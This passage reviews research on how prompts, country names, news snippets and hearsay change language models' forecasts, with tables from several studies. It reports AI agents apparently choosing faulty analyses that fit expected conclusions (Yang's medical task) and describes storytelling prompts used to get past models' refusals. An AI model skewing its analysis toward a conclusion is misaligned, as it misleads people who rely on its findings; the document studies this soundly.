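Metaculus's bot prompt, described in the first section, gives several instructions about how to reason. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a much longer prompt in *Forecast-Dojo*. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket, with no special focus on geopolitics. The table lists the main parts of both prompts. The effects in the last column are inferred from the wording, not measured.

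| Part | Found in | How it could move a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A role, such as "expert forecasting agent" | Both | Unclear |
| Start from the base rate | Forecast-Dojo | Down for rare events such as invasions, up for frequent ones such as border incidents |
| Give extra weight to the status quo | Metaculus | Towards No if Yes means change, towards Yes if the question is whether a leader stays in office |
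| Consider both sides | Both | Towards 50% if the model weighs them equally, and up for a rare event, because the model has to describe how it could happen |
| A warning that overconfidence and hedging both cost points | Forecast-Dojo | Either way |
| Never answer 0 or 1 unless the outcome is certain | Forecast-Dojo | Slightly away from the extremes |
| A fixed format for the last line | Both | Not at all if the model follows it, but otherwise the forecast may be lost |

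The advice about base rates leaves the model a lot of freedom. The Forecast-Dojo prompt suggests a formula for an event that has happened k times in n years, when t years are left:

1 − e^(−kt/n).

Suppose that Greek and Turkish forces had three fatal clashes in the past 30 years, two of them in the past five (invented numbers). The formula puts the probability of another in the next six months at 1 − e^(−3 × 0.5/30), or 4.9%, using the 30-year record, and at 1 − e^(−2 × 0.5/5), or 18.1%, using the five-year record. The prompt has no instruction about which record to use. If an event has never happened, the formula gives exactly zero, even though the prompt also includes an instruction not to answer zero.

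Relying on precedent can also lead to large errors when a government breaks with it. Kacholia (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve*, collected forecasts from nine models on questions that included the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. On average, the models gave an 8% chance that the US National Weather Service would use "Gulf of America" before 1 April 2025, a 12% chance that Apple Maps would, and a 24% chance that Google Maps would. All three did. Kacholia suggests that the models relied too much on historical precedent, although the study didn't test whether different instructions would have prevented this.

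When Ye and colleagues' program can't find a forecast in the required format, it assigns equal probabilities to all the options. GPT-OSS-120B failed to give a usable forecast 19% of the time with research tools and 0% of the time without them, so part of its score with tools came from these substituted forecasts.

### Testing 38 prompts on the same questions

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested many of these instructions separately. The control prompt contained only the question and a request for a percentage in a fixed format. Another 37 prompts each added or changed one thing. The models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. They received no news articles.

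The 100 yes/no questions came from ForecastBench and resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. Some were geopolitical, such as whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea by the end of the year. Others were about interest rates or whether a French weather station would record a higher temperature a week later. There are no separate results for geopolitics.

Each model answered each question once with each prompt. The table shows the results for the control and 12 of the 37 instructions. A negative change in the Brier score means better forecasts.

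| Instruction | Change in Brier score | Average forecast | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Say how often the event would happen in 100 similar cases | −0.014 | 42.7% | 15.2 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 | 42.8% | 15.9 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | 43.5% | 17.2 |
| State a general principle first | −0.011 | 45.5% | 15.1 |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 | 44.8% | 15.2 |
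| "You are a highly accurate superforecaster" | −0.001 | 45.3% | 17.1 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 | 45.8% | 13.7 |
| An explanation of the Brier score | +0.006 | 45.3% | 14.8 |
| A tip for a perfect forecast | +0.006 | 45.8% | 16.0 |
| Don't favour round numbers | +0.011 | 47.9% | 14.1 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 47.6% | 19.9 |
| Propose five answers and select the best | +0.033 | 47.0% | 17.5 |

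If none of the 37 instructions had any effect, about two would still pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Schoenegger and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/37. Results up to that rank count as significant. Only the last two instructions in the table passed, and both made forecasts worse.

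Without any correction, the study's figures imply that five more would have passed: the first four instructions in the table, which helped, and the one about round numbers, which did harm. (The published p-values seem to include the correction twice, but applying it once leads to the same verdict.)

A second, simpler analysis gave more favorable results for the instructions. Asking about 100 similar cases, starting from the base rate and stating a general principle each significantly improved the score, by 0.015 to 0.019, even after correction. But this analysis treats four models' forecasts on one question as independent results. They share an outcome, so one surprising event can make an instruction look good or bad for all four models at once. All 37 comparisons also share one set of control forecasts, and if those scored badly by chance, every instruction would look better than it is.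 That may be why even "Take a deep breath" appeared to improve the score by 0.009 in this analysis.

Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that prompting has a negligible effect on accuracy. That seems too strong. In the main analysis, an improvement had to reach about 0.016 to survive the correction, so a gain of 0.01 would usually have gone undetected. A gain of that size would be half the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters on ForecastBench in autumn 2025. The study does show that none of these instructions brought a large improvement, and that two of them reduced accuracy.

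The harm from Bayesian reasoning is surprising, since good forecasters are supposed to update a base rate on new evidence. The models were told to start with a prior probability and calculate a new one for each piece of information. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models imitated the form of the calculation without doing it properly. Working through the arithmetic nearly eliminated errors in Jhang's artificial tasks, but those tasks supplied the numbers. A model forecasting a coup without any news has to guess them, and the result is still a guess, as Ye and colleagues note in their prompt.

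Both harmful instructions also moved forecasts further from 50%, which reduces accuracy when a model has little relevant information. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because reasoning step by step moved forecasts about as far as choosing among five answers did, and its estimated effect on accuracy was positive.

Offering the models a tip for extreme forecasts moved their forecasts only slightly further from 50%, by less than three percentage points on average. The tip was $100 for a forecast of 0% or 100%, falling by $2 per percentage point to nothing at 50%. Read literally, the offer rewarded extreme forecasts even when they were wrong, so a model would earn the most by always answering 0% or 100%.

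### Longer prompts did no better

Real forecasting prompts combine many instructions, so Schoenegger and colleagues ran a second study with 18 longer prompts. They made these by combining the more promising instructions from the first study, using automatic prompt-writing tools from OpenAI and Anthropic, and adapting prompts from published research. They also added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, which work through a problem before answering.

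No prompt significantly improved accuracy. The largest gain was 0.009, from a prompt that combined all the promising instructions from research on human judgement. Starting from the base rate and reasoning step by step had each seemed to gain 0.011 in the first study, but a prompt with both gained nothing in the second. This casts doubt on the earlier gains, because the second study reused the same 100 questions, which should have favoured instructions that had already done well on them.

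One prompt, written by superforecasters, significantly worsened the Brier score, by 0.023. The model has to give the odds of the event, write two or three related statements, give the odds of the event if each statement is true, and then combine all these into one forecast.

The prompt leaves out the probability of each related statement and the probability of the event if that statement is false, both of which this calculation needs (see the rule for scenarios in the section on rewording). Someone who considers how likely a war is if a border clash happens, but not how unlikely the clash is, will probably overestimate the risk of war. The average forecast with this prompt was 50%, compared with 38% for the prompt that combined base rates with the question about 100 similar cases. The missing steps may explain the difference, but nobody has tested this.

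### The same average score can hide different forecasts

An instruction can change a model's forecasts a lot without changing its average Brier score. Suppose one prompt leads a model to give every border crisis a 4% chance of becoming a war, and another leads it to give 12%. If 8% of the crises become wars, both forecasts are four points off, so their expected Brier scores are the same, but an insurer that set premiums in proportion to the forecasts would charge three times as much with the second prompt.

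Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out. If an instruction moves a forecast from f to f + d and the outcome is o, the Brier score on that question changes by

(f + d − o)² − (f − o)² = d² + 2d(f − o).

The first term always worsens the score. The second improves it when the forecast moves towards the outcome and worsens it further when the forecast moves away. The average can stay near zero even if d is large on most questions, as long as the improvements offset the losses.

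This seems to have happened in the study of 38 prompts. The tip changed the average Brier score by only 0.002 in the simpler analysis, but the changes in individual forecasts' scores had a standard deviation of 0.137. Most of these forecasts were near 50%, where moving a forecast by 10 points changes its Brier score by about 0.1, so a standard deviation of 0.137 suggests typical shifts of about 14 points. Printing the question twice adds no information, but it seems to have moved forecasts by about nine points.

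Some of this movement must be random. The researchers set the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model choose the most likely word piece at each step, but answers can still vary between runs, as Kacholia found at the same setting. Because the researchers ran each prompt only once per question, the study can't separate the effect of an instruction from this noise.

The averages also suggest that part of the difference in accuracy came from how high or low the forecasts were overall. The six instructions with the lowest average forecasts all scored better than the control, while five of the six with the highest averages scored worse. Instructions about base rates may have helped mainly by lowering forecasts that were too high for these 100 questions. The same instructions could make forecasts less accurate on a set of questions where more of the events happened.

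An experiment on football shows the same contrast more cleanly. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) tested seven models with two versions of a prompt, one asking first for the score of a match and the other first for the probabilities of a win, draw or loss. The average Brier scores differed by only 0.0008 (95% confidence interval −0.0044 to 0.0029). They did not reveal that asking for probabilities first increased the share of predicted 1–1 draws by about four percentage points, while the average probability of a draw fell slightly.

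### Searching for better prompts automatically

People may be bad at guessing which instructions help a model. In 2025, Wilson at Metaculus used a program to search for better ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first wrote 25 alternatives to Metaculus's usual bot prompt. The program tried these on 112 training questions, and Gemini then revised and combined the five best to produce more. After 100 prompts, the program tested the leading ones on 230 separate questions.

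All the questions were yes/no questions from Metaculus, with no separate results for geopolitics. The models got recent news articles but no background text. Since the events hadn't resolved yet, Wilson scored each forecast against the crowd's forecast on Metaculus instead of the outcome. If the crowd's probability is c and the model's is p, the score is

100 × [c(1 + log₂ p) + (1 − c)(1 + log₂(1 − p))].

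The table gives the scores with 90% confidence intervals, and higher scores are better. Answering 50% every time scores 0, and copying the crowd would have earned the maximum of 38.8 on the test questions. The program searched separately for each model, so each row has different new prompts.

| Model | Metaculus's usual prompt | First new prompt | Second new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 ± 8.0 | 0.4 ± 7.1 | 11.7 ± 4.9 |
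| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 ± 6.3 | 21.5 ± 4.0 | 19.7 ± 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 ± 3.9 | 16.3 ± 6.6 | 18.1 ± 3.5 |

The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, gained the most. With the usual prompt it did worse than answering 50% to every question, so it had the most room to improve. GPT-4.1 gained about five to six points, but the intervals overlap. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, did slightly worse with the prompts the program developed for it.

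Wilson then tried GPT-4.1's new prompts on other models. They also helped GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, from the same company, but lowered the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Wilson takes this as a tentative sign that good prompts carry over between models from one provider, though with only five models the pattern could easily be chance. The results do mean that comparing models with a single prompt may favour some over others.

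The search also found many prompts that did worse than the original, and these did badly again on the test questions. From a quick look, Wilson noticed that prompts with "Bayesian" in their names tended to be among the weaker ones. This agrees with Schoenegger and colleagues' result, which came from different questions and mostly different models.

Scoring against the crowd avoids waiting for the events, and a lucky outcome can't make a bad forecast look good. But the method treats the crowd as correct. Suppose the crowd gives a coup a 10% chance and the true risk is 3%. A model that answers 3% scores 45.5, while one that answers 10% scores 53.1. If the score used the true risk, the model that answered 3% would score higher, 80.6 to 75.3. A search based on this score can therefore select prompts that make a model agree with the crowd even where the crowd is wrong. Wilson's results show that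 some prompts bring some models closer to the Metaculus crowd. That probably means better forecasts on most questions, but the proper test would be to score the forecasts against actual outcomes.

Other attempts to improve prompts automatically have failed. Kacholia tested nine models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on Metaculus questions about politics, sport, entertainment and business. After every five or ten forecasts, Kacholia gave each model its predictions, the outcomes, its Brier score and a summary of what had happened, then asked it to reflect on its mistakes and update its own prompt. The models didn't become more accurate, although 49 test questions may be too few to detect a modest gain.

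*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes another evolutionary search for prompts, which barely changed the model's forecasting performance. The paper is mainly about changing the model itself through further training.

Kacholia also found a sign that a model's written reasoning can matter less than it seems. When asked whether Yoon Suk Yeol would still be South Korea's president at the end of 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet began with a sensible analysis of the impeachment process but drifted halfway through into an imaginary conversation about Paris. The model still had the best average Brier score of the nine models. If a model can forecast comparatively well after reasoning like this, it is less surprising that advice on how to reason often has little effect.

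### Stories set in the future

A more unusual approach is to ask for a story instead of a forecast. In *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write scenes set after an event, in which a character mentions what happened. They ran each prompt 100 times in mid-2023. The prompts covered the Oscars, US inflation and US unemployment in 2022, not geopolitical events. The models' training data officially ended before then, in September 2021.

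When asked to write stories, GPT-4 correctly named Will Smith as Best Actor in all 100 runs and Jessica Chastain as Best Actress in 42, but it failed to predict Best Picture. Its answers to direct questions were much less accurate, often worse than random guessing. In one story about the economic data, Jerome Powell, then head of the US central bank, read out each month's figures in a speech. The inflation figures GPT-4 invented for him were on average close to what American consumers had expected in surveys, but further from actual inflation. Telling the model about Russia's invasion of Ukraine made the figures less accurate.

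Pham and Cunningham argue that storytelling gives access to predictive ability that direct questions don't reach. But the models refused to answer the direct questions about inflation and unemployment, so there were no direct forecasts on these topics to compare with the stories. Pham and Cunningham themselves suspect that OpenAI had discouraged ChatGPT from making predictions. Getting around refusals matters much less with models that readily answer forecasting questions. In Schoenegger and colleagues' first study, GPT-4o refused more often than any other model, but only about 4% of the time.

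GPT-4's perfect result for Will Smith could also mean that its training data included some text from 2022. Pham and Cunningham tried to rule this out by asking the models about lottery numbers, college basketball results and the most successful films of early 2022, and the models couldn't answer. This makes a general leak less likely, but it doesn't rule out a leak of text about the Oscars, which were widely reported.

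*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* provides a better comparison, because Janna Lu gave the models the same news articles with both prompts. The study used 12 models and 334 Metaculus questions from July to September 2024, 112 of them about politics and government, with another 130 questions from later that year as a check. The direct prompt told the model it was a superforecaster and asked it to start from base rates and weigh the arguments on each side. The story prompt asked for a short film script, set the day after the event should have happened, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the result and say what probability their models had given.

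The table shows Brier scores for six of the models, using the median of five forecasts per question. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is a common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Direct, 334 questions | Story, 334 questions | Direct, 130 questions | Story, 130 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 | 0.138 | 0.154 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.158 | 0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 | 0.184 | 0.268 |
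| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 | 0.177 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 | 0.193 | 0.190 |

The story made 11 of the 12 models less accurate on the main set and 10 of them less accurate on the smaller one. For o3, the most accurate model with the direct prompt, the loss on the main set was 0.063, about twice the loss from the worst instruction in Schoenegger and colleagues' first study. On the 112 political questions, the story made nine of the 12 models less accurate and the other three, GPT-4o and the two Qwen models, slightly more accurate. This count assumes that the paper's tables by topic have swapped o3-pro's two sets of scores, as the overall averages imply.

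Lu's story prompt changed more than the fictional setting, so its results don't show that fiction itself harms forecasts. The prompt also limited the script to fewer than 150 words, described the experts' models as never wrong, and left out the advice about base rates and arguments. The script had to decide whether the event happened and then give a probability on the matching side of 50%. That format suits a forecaster who knows the outcome, but it is awkward for one who sees a 40% risk of war and must first state that no war happened. A cleaner test would put the same reasoning instructions in both prompts and change only the fictional setting.

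No one appears to have published a replication of either story experiment with models from 2026. On current evidence, it is better to ask for a political forecast directly.

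## Country names, news reports and dates in the prompt

Unlike instructions about how to reason, details such as the names of the countries, recent news articles and today's date give a model information about an event. Most forecasting prompts include such details, and a good forecaster responds to them. A model isn't automatically inconsistent if its forecast changes when these details do, as it would be if only the phrasing had changed, but it is hard to work out how much of the change is justified.

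### China, Turkey and "State A"

Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, tested how a country's name affects AI agents' estimates when the evidence stays the same. The agents were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all able to open files, run code and decide how to analyse data. Each agent received a dataset about an attempt to seize or neutralise an island in 2028, and had to estimate the attacker's chance of "decisive success" and say whether success was more likely than not. Decisive success meant that the attacker achieved its main aims and the result held despite any outside help that arrived in time.

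In one version of the prompt, the attacker was China and the island was Taiwan. In another they were Turkey and Cyprus, and in a third they were "State A" and "State B". All three versions used the same numbers, which Yang had made up so that the true probability was always 58%.

The dataset had 843 records: 31 historical cases, 76 expert assessments and 736 runs of a military simulation. They included measures such as the defender's readiness and the number of days before outside support would matter. Some of the estimates were above 50% and others below, so the answer depended on how an agent combined them. As an invented example, suppose the historical cases average 70%, the expert assessments 60% and the simulation runs 45%. Two defensible methods then give opposite answers. Averaging all the records gives 47%, or "no", because 87% of them are simulation runs, while giving the three sources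 equal weight gives 58%, or "yes".

Yang had first measured the agents' expectations without any data by repeatedly asking them which of two claims was more likely. All of them rated decisive success as more likely for Turkey against Cyprus than for China against Taiwan. When given identical data, they also generally gave the attacker a higher probability of success when it was called Turkey than when it was called China. GPT-5.6 Sol was a partial exception because the names made no difference to its yes/no answers.

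Yang recorded the agents' commands and found signs that they picked the evidence that suited them. These signs were clearer in a medical version of the experiment than in the geopolitical one. In the medical task, the agents analysed 20,000 invented patient records to find out whether an exposure caused throat cancer. Yang called the exposure alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or "exposure X". In one dataset the exposure was harmful, but an agent could hide much of the harm by wrongly adjusting for doctor's visits and medicines recorded afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 settled on that faulty analysis in 66% of the runs about vaccines and 6% of those about alcohol.

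An agent might have had a good reason for this if it believed that vaccines and alcohol affect later doctor's visits differently. Yang therefore made a second dataset in which the exposure was harmless and the same mistake made it look harmful. A belief about doctor's visits should lead to the same choices in both datasets. But GLM-5.2 made the mistake more often for vaccines in the first dataset (72% of runs, against 40% for alcohol) and more often for alcohol in the second (20%, against none for vaccines). Gemini's choices reversed too, though it rarely made the mistake. Claude made it only in the first dataset. Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, the selective use of evidence to reach an expected conclusion.

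Clearer instructions narrowed the gap between the alcohol and vaccine runs. On the first dataset, GLM-5.2 originally concluded that the exposure was harmful in 100% of the alcohol runs and 12% of the vaccine runs. When Yang specified which effect to estimate and pointed out which measurements came after the exposure, the vaccine figure rose to 46%. The equivalent for a Taiwan forecast would be to tell the agent in advance how to weight historical cases, experts and simulations, though nobody has tested whether that would narrow the gap between the names.

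### When a name is legitimate information

The names "China" and "Taiwan" tell a forecaster about the width of the strait, the forces on either side and the likelihood of American intervention. Someone who wants to know the real chance of a Chinese success should want the model to use all this. Bayes' theorem shows how far the forecasts could reasonably differ:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

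The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the attacker would succeed than if it would fail. Suppose the dataset would move a forecaster from 50% to 58%, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.38. A forecaster who first gave China a 30% chance of success should then move to 37%, and one who first gave Turkey a 70% chance should move to 76%. Neither forecaster is biased, though their forecasts differ by 39 points after the same evidence.

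Even so, such a shift can be a mistake. The dataset already covers outside support, so a forecaster who started with a low estimate for China because of expected American help, then lowered it again for the same reason, would be counting that help twice. An analyst who plans to combine several bodies of evidence also needs to know what each one shows without the model's own opinion of China mixed in. If the analyst runs five reports through the same model, that opinion could be counted five times in the final assessment.

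Yang's figures can't show whether the shifts were the right size, because the initial questions asked only which claim was more likely. An agent that gave Turkey 51% and China 50% would choose Turkey every time, so it would look as convinced as one that gave them 90% and 10%. A better test would ask for a probability before and after showing the data, under each set of names, and compare the change with the formula above. The "State A" version would also give a rough measure of how much of a real forecast comes from the evidence supplied and how much from the names.

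### Approval of a policy depends on who backs it

Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, found that country names had large effects in a setting where such effects are harder to justify. Four models rated two dull international policies from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly support). The policies would create shared platforms, one for customs paperwork and one for reporting cyberattacks. The last sentence of the prompt named the policy's supporter. Each average in the table comes from 20 ratings. In each cell, the first number is from a prompt that asked only for a score, and the second is from a prompt that also asked for a short justification.

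| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 / 82.2 | 78.6 / 82.5 | 66.6 / 70.2 | 63.2 / 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0 / 72.0 | 72.0 / 72.0 | 54.5 / 53.9 | 56.9 / 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 / 85.0 | 83.0 / 81.2 | 49.9 / 69.2 | 36.2 / 52.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 85.2 / 74.8 | 83.5 / 74.5 | 84.8 / 61.5 | 81.0 / 47.8 |

These are ratings of approval, not forecasts, and a model can disapprove of a policy it thinks is certain to go ahead. Still, the same associations could affect a forecast. In justifying their ratings, the models treated American or European support as a sign that a policy was credible and feasible, and Chinese or Russian support as a warning about surveillance or hidden motives. A model asked whether 30 countries will join the customs platform by 2028 might well reason the same way. It might be right to, since other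 governments also care who is behind a proposal.

Part of the penalty depended on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the customs platform 8 points lower with Chinese support than with American support, and the cyber platform about 27 points lower. The larger gap makes some sense, because sharing reports of cyberattacks with a rival is riskier than sharing export forms. This explains Gemini's penalty for Russia much less well, which was 48.5 points even on the customs platform.

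DeepSeek, the only Chinese model of the four, rated policies almost the same regardless of who supported them until it was asked to give reasons. Asking for reasons lowered its rating of Russian-backed policies by 33 points but raised Gemini's by 16. Forecasting prompts very often ask for reasons before the number. If this result carries over to forecasts, the effect of a country's name could depend on whether the prompt asks for an explanation, and a test that doesn't ask for one could miss the effect.

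### News doesn't always help

Language models lack news from after their training, which should make them worse at forecasting later events, so nearly all forecasting systems search for news first. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested how much this helps. It used 150 questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold, all from January to July 2025, with 25 in each of six categories. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 answered each question twice, once with only the question and its date and once with up to ten news snippets from before that date.

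The table shows the share of correct Yes or No answers, averaged over the four models.

| Category | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| All | 64% | 62% |

Adding news to the prompt made no real difference to accuracy overall, and accuracy on geopolitics fell. But each category had only 25 questions, so a single question changes a model's accuracy by four points. The drop in geopolitics came from GPT-4.1 getting three fewer questions right and two other models getting one fewer each. GPT-5, the newest model tested, scored 84% with and without news. This is weak evidence that news harms geopolitical forecasts, but it suggests that a few snippets added little.

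Accuracy is also a crude measure, since it treats 51% and 99% as the same forecast. The study also reports Brier scores, but at least some of them can't be right. Without news, GPT-4.1 answered 22 of the 25 geopolitical questions correctly but got a Brier score of 0.40. If each forecast was on the same side of 50% as the model's Yes or No answer, each right answer would add at most 0.25 to the total and each wrong one at most 1, so the average could not exceed 0.34.

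The answer format probably explains this. The prompt asked for Yes or No followed by a "confidence" from 0 to 1, and the published examples suggest that models used the number in two ways. One answer was No with 0.34, apparently meaning a 34% chance of Yes, and another was No with 0.85, apparently meaning 85% sure of No. A program that reads 0.85 as the chance of Yes would score the second answer as a very bad forecast when it was a good one.

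The study is most useful for its examples of news leading models to wrong forecasts. One question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model said No, citing precedent and the difficulty of making such a change. After reading headlines from April and May that called a rise to 150% "likely", it switched to Yes. The tariffs didn't go that high. Karkar and Chopra call this error overweighting rumours.

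A second kind of mistake is called recency bias. One model correctly rated it unlikely that the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June, then reversed its forecast when given a few days of excited reports about record highs. The third kind is "definition drift", where the news changes how the model interprets the question. Asked whether "MATS" applications would open in March, a model without news correctly interpreted MATS as an academic programme. When given search results about the Mid-America Trucking Show, it interpreted MATS as the trucking show instead.

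The prompt may have made this last mistake more likely. It began with an instruction to rephrase and expand the question, and it included only the question's title, not the resolution criteria. Geopolitical questions often contain terms that could shift in meaning in the same way, such as "invasion", "ceasefire" or "recognise", and newspapers use them more loosely than resolution criteria do. Putting the criteria after the news, right before the request for a number, would be an easy precaution.

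Karkar and Chopra don't say how often each mistake occurred, and news must also have corrected some wrong answers, or accuracy would have fallen much further. The tariff example does point to a general problem, because a search for news about an event mostly finds articles by people who think it might happen. Suppose a tariff rise starts with a 5% chance, and a headline calling it likely is three times as probable if the rise is coming as if it isn't. One such headline should raise the forecast to about 14%. If five newspapers carry the same news agency story and the model treats them as five independent pieces of evidence, the forecast rises to about 93%.

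### Facts and hearsay

Most news about a war consists of claims, often from people with an interest in being believed. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured how much less a model's forecast moves when it gets information second-hand. The study used everyday scenes from photo captions, not geopolitics. A model read a description of a scene and gave the probability that a statement about it was true. In separate sessions, it also read an extra sentence that made the statement either more or less likely, and that began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

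If p₊ is the model's probability after the supporting sentence and p₋ its probability after the opposing one, the average movement in the right direction is

(p₊ − p₋)/2.

Jhang also varied the answer format, asking for either a single percentage or the five weighted estimates described in the section on percentages and odds. The main tests covered 15 combinations of model and settings. The table shows six of them, with movements in percentage points.

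| Model | One estimate, fact | One estimate, hearsay | Five estimates, fact | Moves in the wrong direction with one estimate, fact / hearsay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 19.9 | 22.8 | 9% / 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 18.9 | 22.5 | 8% / 13% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | 28.3 | 24.2 | 24.6 | 5% / 8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.6 | 16.7 | 15.3 | 16% / 19% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 16.6 | 10.7 | 15% / 17% |
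| OLMo 2 7B | 20.0 | 15.2 | 6.3 | 16% / 22% |

Claims presented as hearsay moved the forecasts 2 to 9 points less than claims presented as fact in 13 of the 15 combinations. In the other two, one of which involved GPT-OSS-120B, the difference was too small to be sure of. Most models therefore respond to the source of a claim, but only slightly. For the models in the table, a claim attributed to an anonymous "someone" had 76% to 95% of the influence of an established fact.

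Jhang makes no claim about whether that is too much, because the dataset gives only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability. An anonymous claim that a general has defected deserves far more suspicion than a statement that a man in a park has a dog, since people mostly tell the truth about such everyday things. The study doesn't show whether models would treat the anonymous claim with more suspicion.

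It does show that the models discounted opposing hearsay more than supporting hearsay, which can't be explained by their simply trusting the speaker a little less. If a forecaster thinks there is a chance r that the speaker knows what happened, and otherwise ignores the remark, hearsay should move the forecast r times as much as a fact would, in either direction. GPT-6.1 Sol's forecasts rose by an average of 23.3 points after supporting hearsay, 90% of the effect of a supporting fact, but fell by 16.5 points after opposing hearsay, 67% of the effect of an opposing fact. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed a similar imbalance. Hearsay also caused more movements in the wrong direction, which no fixed value of r would produce. If this happened with war news, an unconfirmed report of an attack would move a forecast of war more than an unconfirmed denial.

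For the two small models at the bottom of the table, the answer format mattered more than the source. Asking OLMo 2 for five estimates instead of one cut its response to new facts by about two-thirds. When asked for a single estimate, these models often answered 5% or less, or 95% or more. Asking for five made such answers rare, but it also pulled the "before" and "after" probabilities closer together. Researchers studying how models react to news could therefore find a strong or weak reaction depending on how they ask for the number. The effect was much smaller for the larger models, and Jhang couldn't detect one for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

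### Forecasts during the 2026 war with Iran

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested five models on the first days of the war between the United States, Israel and Iran. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026 and gave each model news published before each one. There were 158 articles available at the first moment and 1,787 at the last, but the prompt could hold only about 120,000 tokens. The newest articles came first and the oldest were dropped when the prompt was full, so the prompt favoured recent news. The researchers kept articles that repeated the same story, to imitate what a real forecaster would find.

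On 27 February, the day before the strikes, the models' forecasts of an American attack on Iran ranged from 75% for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash to 90% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models were also asked, with the same 158 articles, whether Washington might prioritise sanctions or diplomacy over military action. The published scores imply that GPT-5.4 put this at 60%, Gemini at 65% and Claude at 36%. A government can lead with diplomacy and still attack, but GPT-5.4's two forecasts are hard to reconcile. It seems to have relied on the military build-up to answer the first question and on reports of progress at the Geneva talks to answer the second.

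A similar difference appeared on 1 March, after missiles flew towards British bases on Cyprus. The scores imply that Gemini gave direct British involvement a 65% chance and Claude 18%. Gemini's answer emphasised calls from opposition politicians such as Nigel Farage for Britain to join in, while Claude's cited the Royal Navy's lack of warships in the Gulf. Demands from people outside government are easy to find in the news, but they are weak evidence of what the government will do.

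The 42 scored questions differed from one moment to the next, so they don't show how any single forecast changed. To track such changes, Li and colleagues asked the same five broad questions every time, including how and when the conflict would wind down. The table is based on their own summary of the answers.

| Date | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash | Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
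| 27–28 February | 1–4 weeks to a tactical easing | 2–8 weeks to the outline of a ceasefire | 2–4 weeks for the decisive phase | 2–6 weeks to military de-escalation |
| 1–3 March | 1–3 weeks to an informal pause | 3–8 weeks to a pause from exhaustion | 4–8 weeks to the end of intense combat | 4–8 weeks to a tactical pause |
| 6 March | 2–4 weeks to a first real easing | 6–12 weeks to a formal framework | 4–8 weeks of intense pressure | 4–8 weeks to de-escalation |

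The models mostly came to expect a longer war, which seems a sensible response to a widening conflict. But the milestones changed too, and a formal framework takes longer to reach than a pause. The definition of a global war also drifted. The models always said the conflict was unlikely to become one in the traditional sense, but after the attacks on energy supplies they began to describe a "globalized regional war", counting economic disruption as well as fighting between great powers. Without fixed resolution criteria, a reader can't tell whether the models changed their view of the war or their use of the word "global".

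Li and colleagues present their study mainly as an analysis of reasoning, and its scores need even more caution than the researchers suggest. They report 1 minus the average distance between forecast and outcome, and the models averaged 0.72. This isn't a proper scoring rule, because it can reward exaggerated forecasts. If an event has a 70% chance, an honest forecaster can expect to score 0.58, but one who answers 100% can expect 0.70. The questions also had no deadline. The researchers counted an event as not having happened if it hadn't occurred by the time they wrote the paper, at least a week later. Gemini's 65% for British involvement might have been reasonable for the whole war but far too high for one week.

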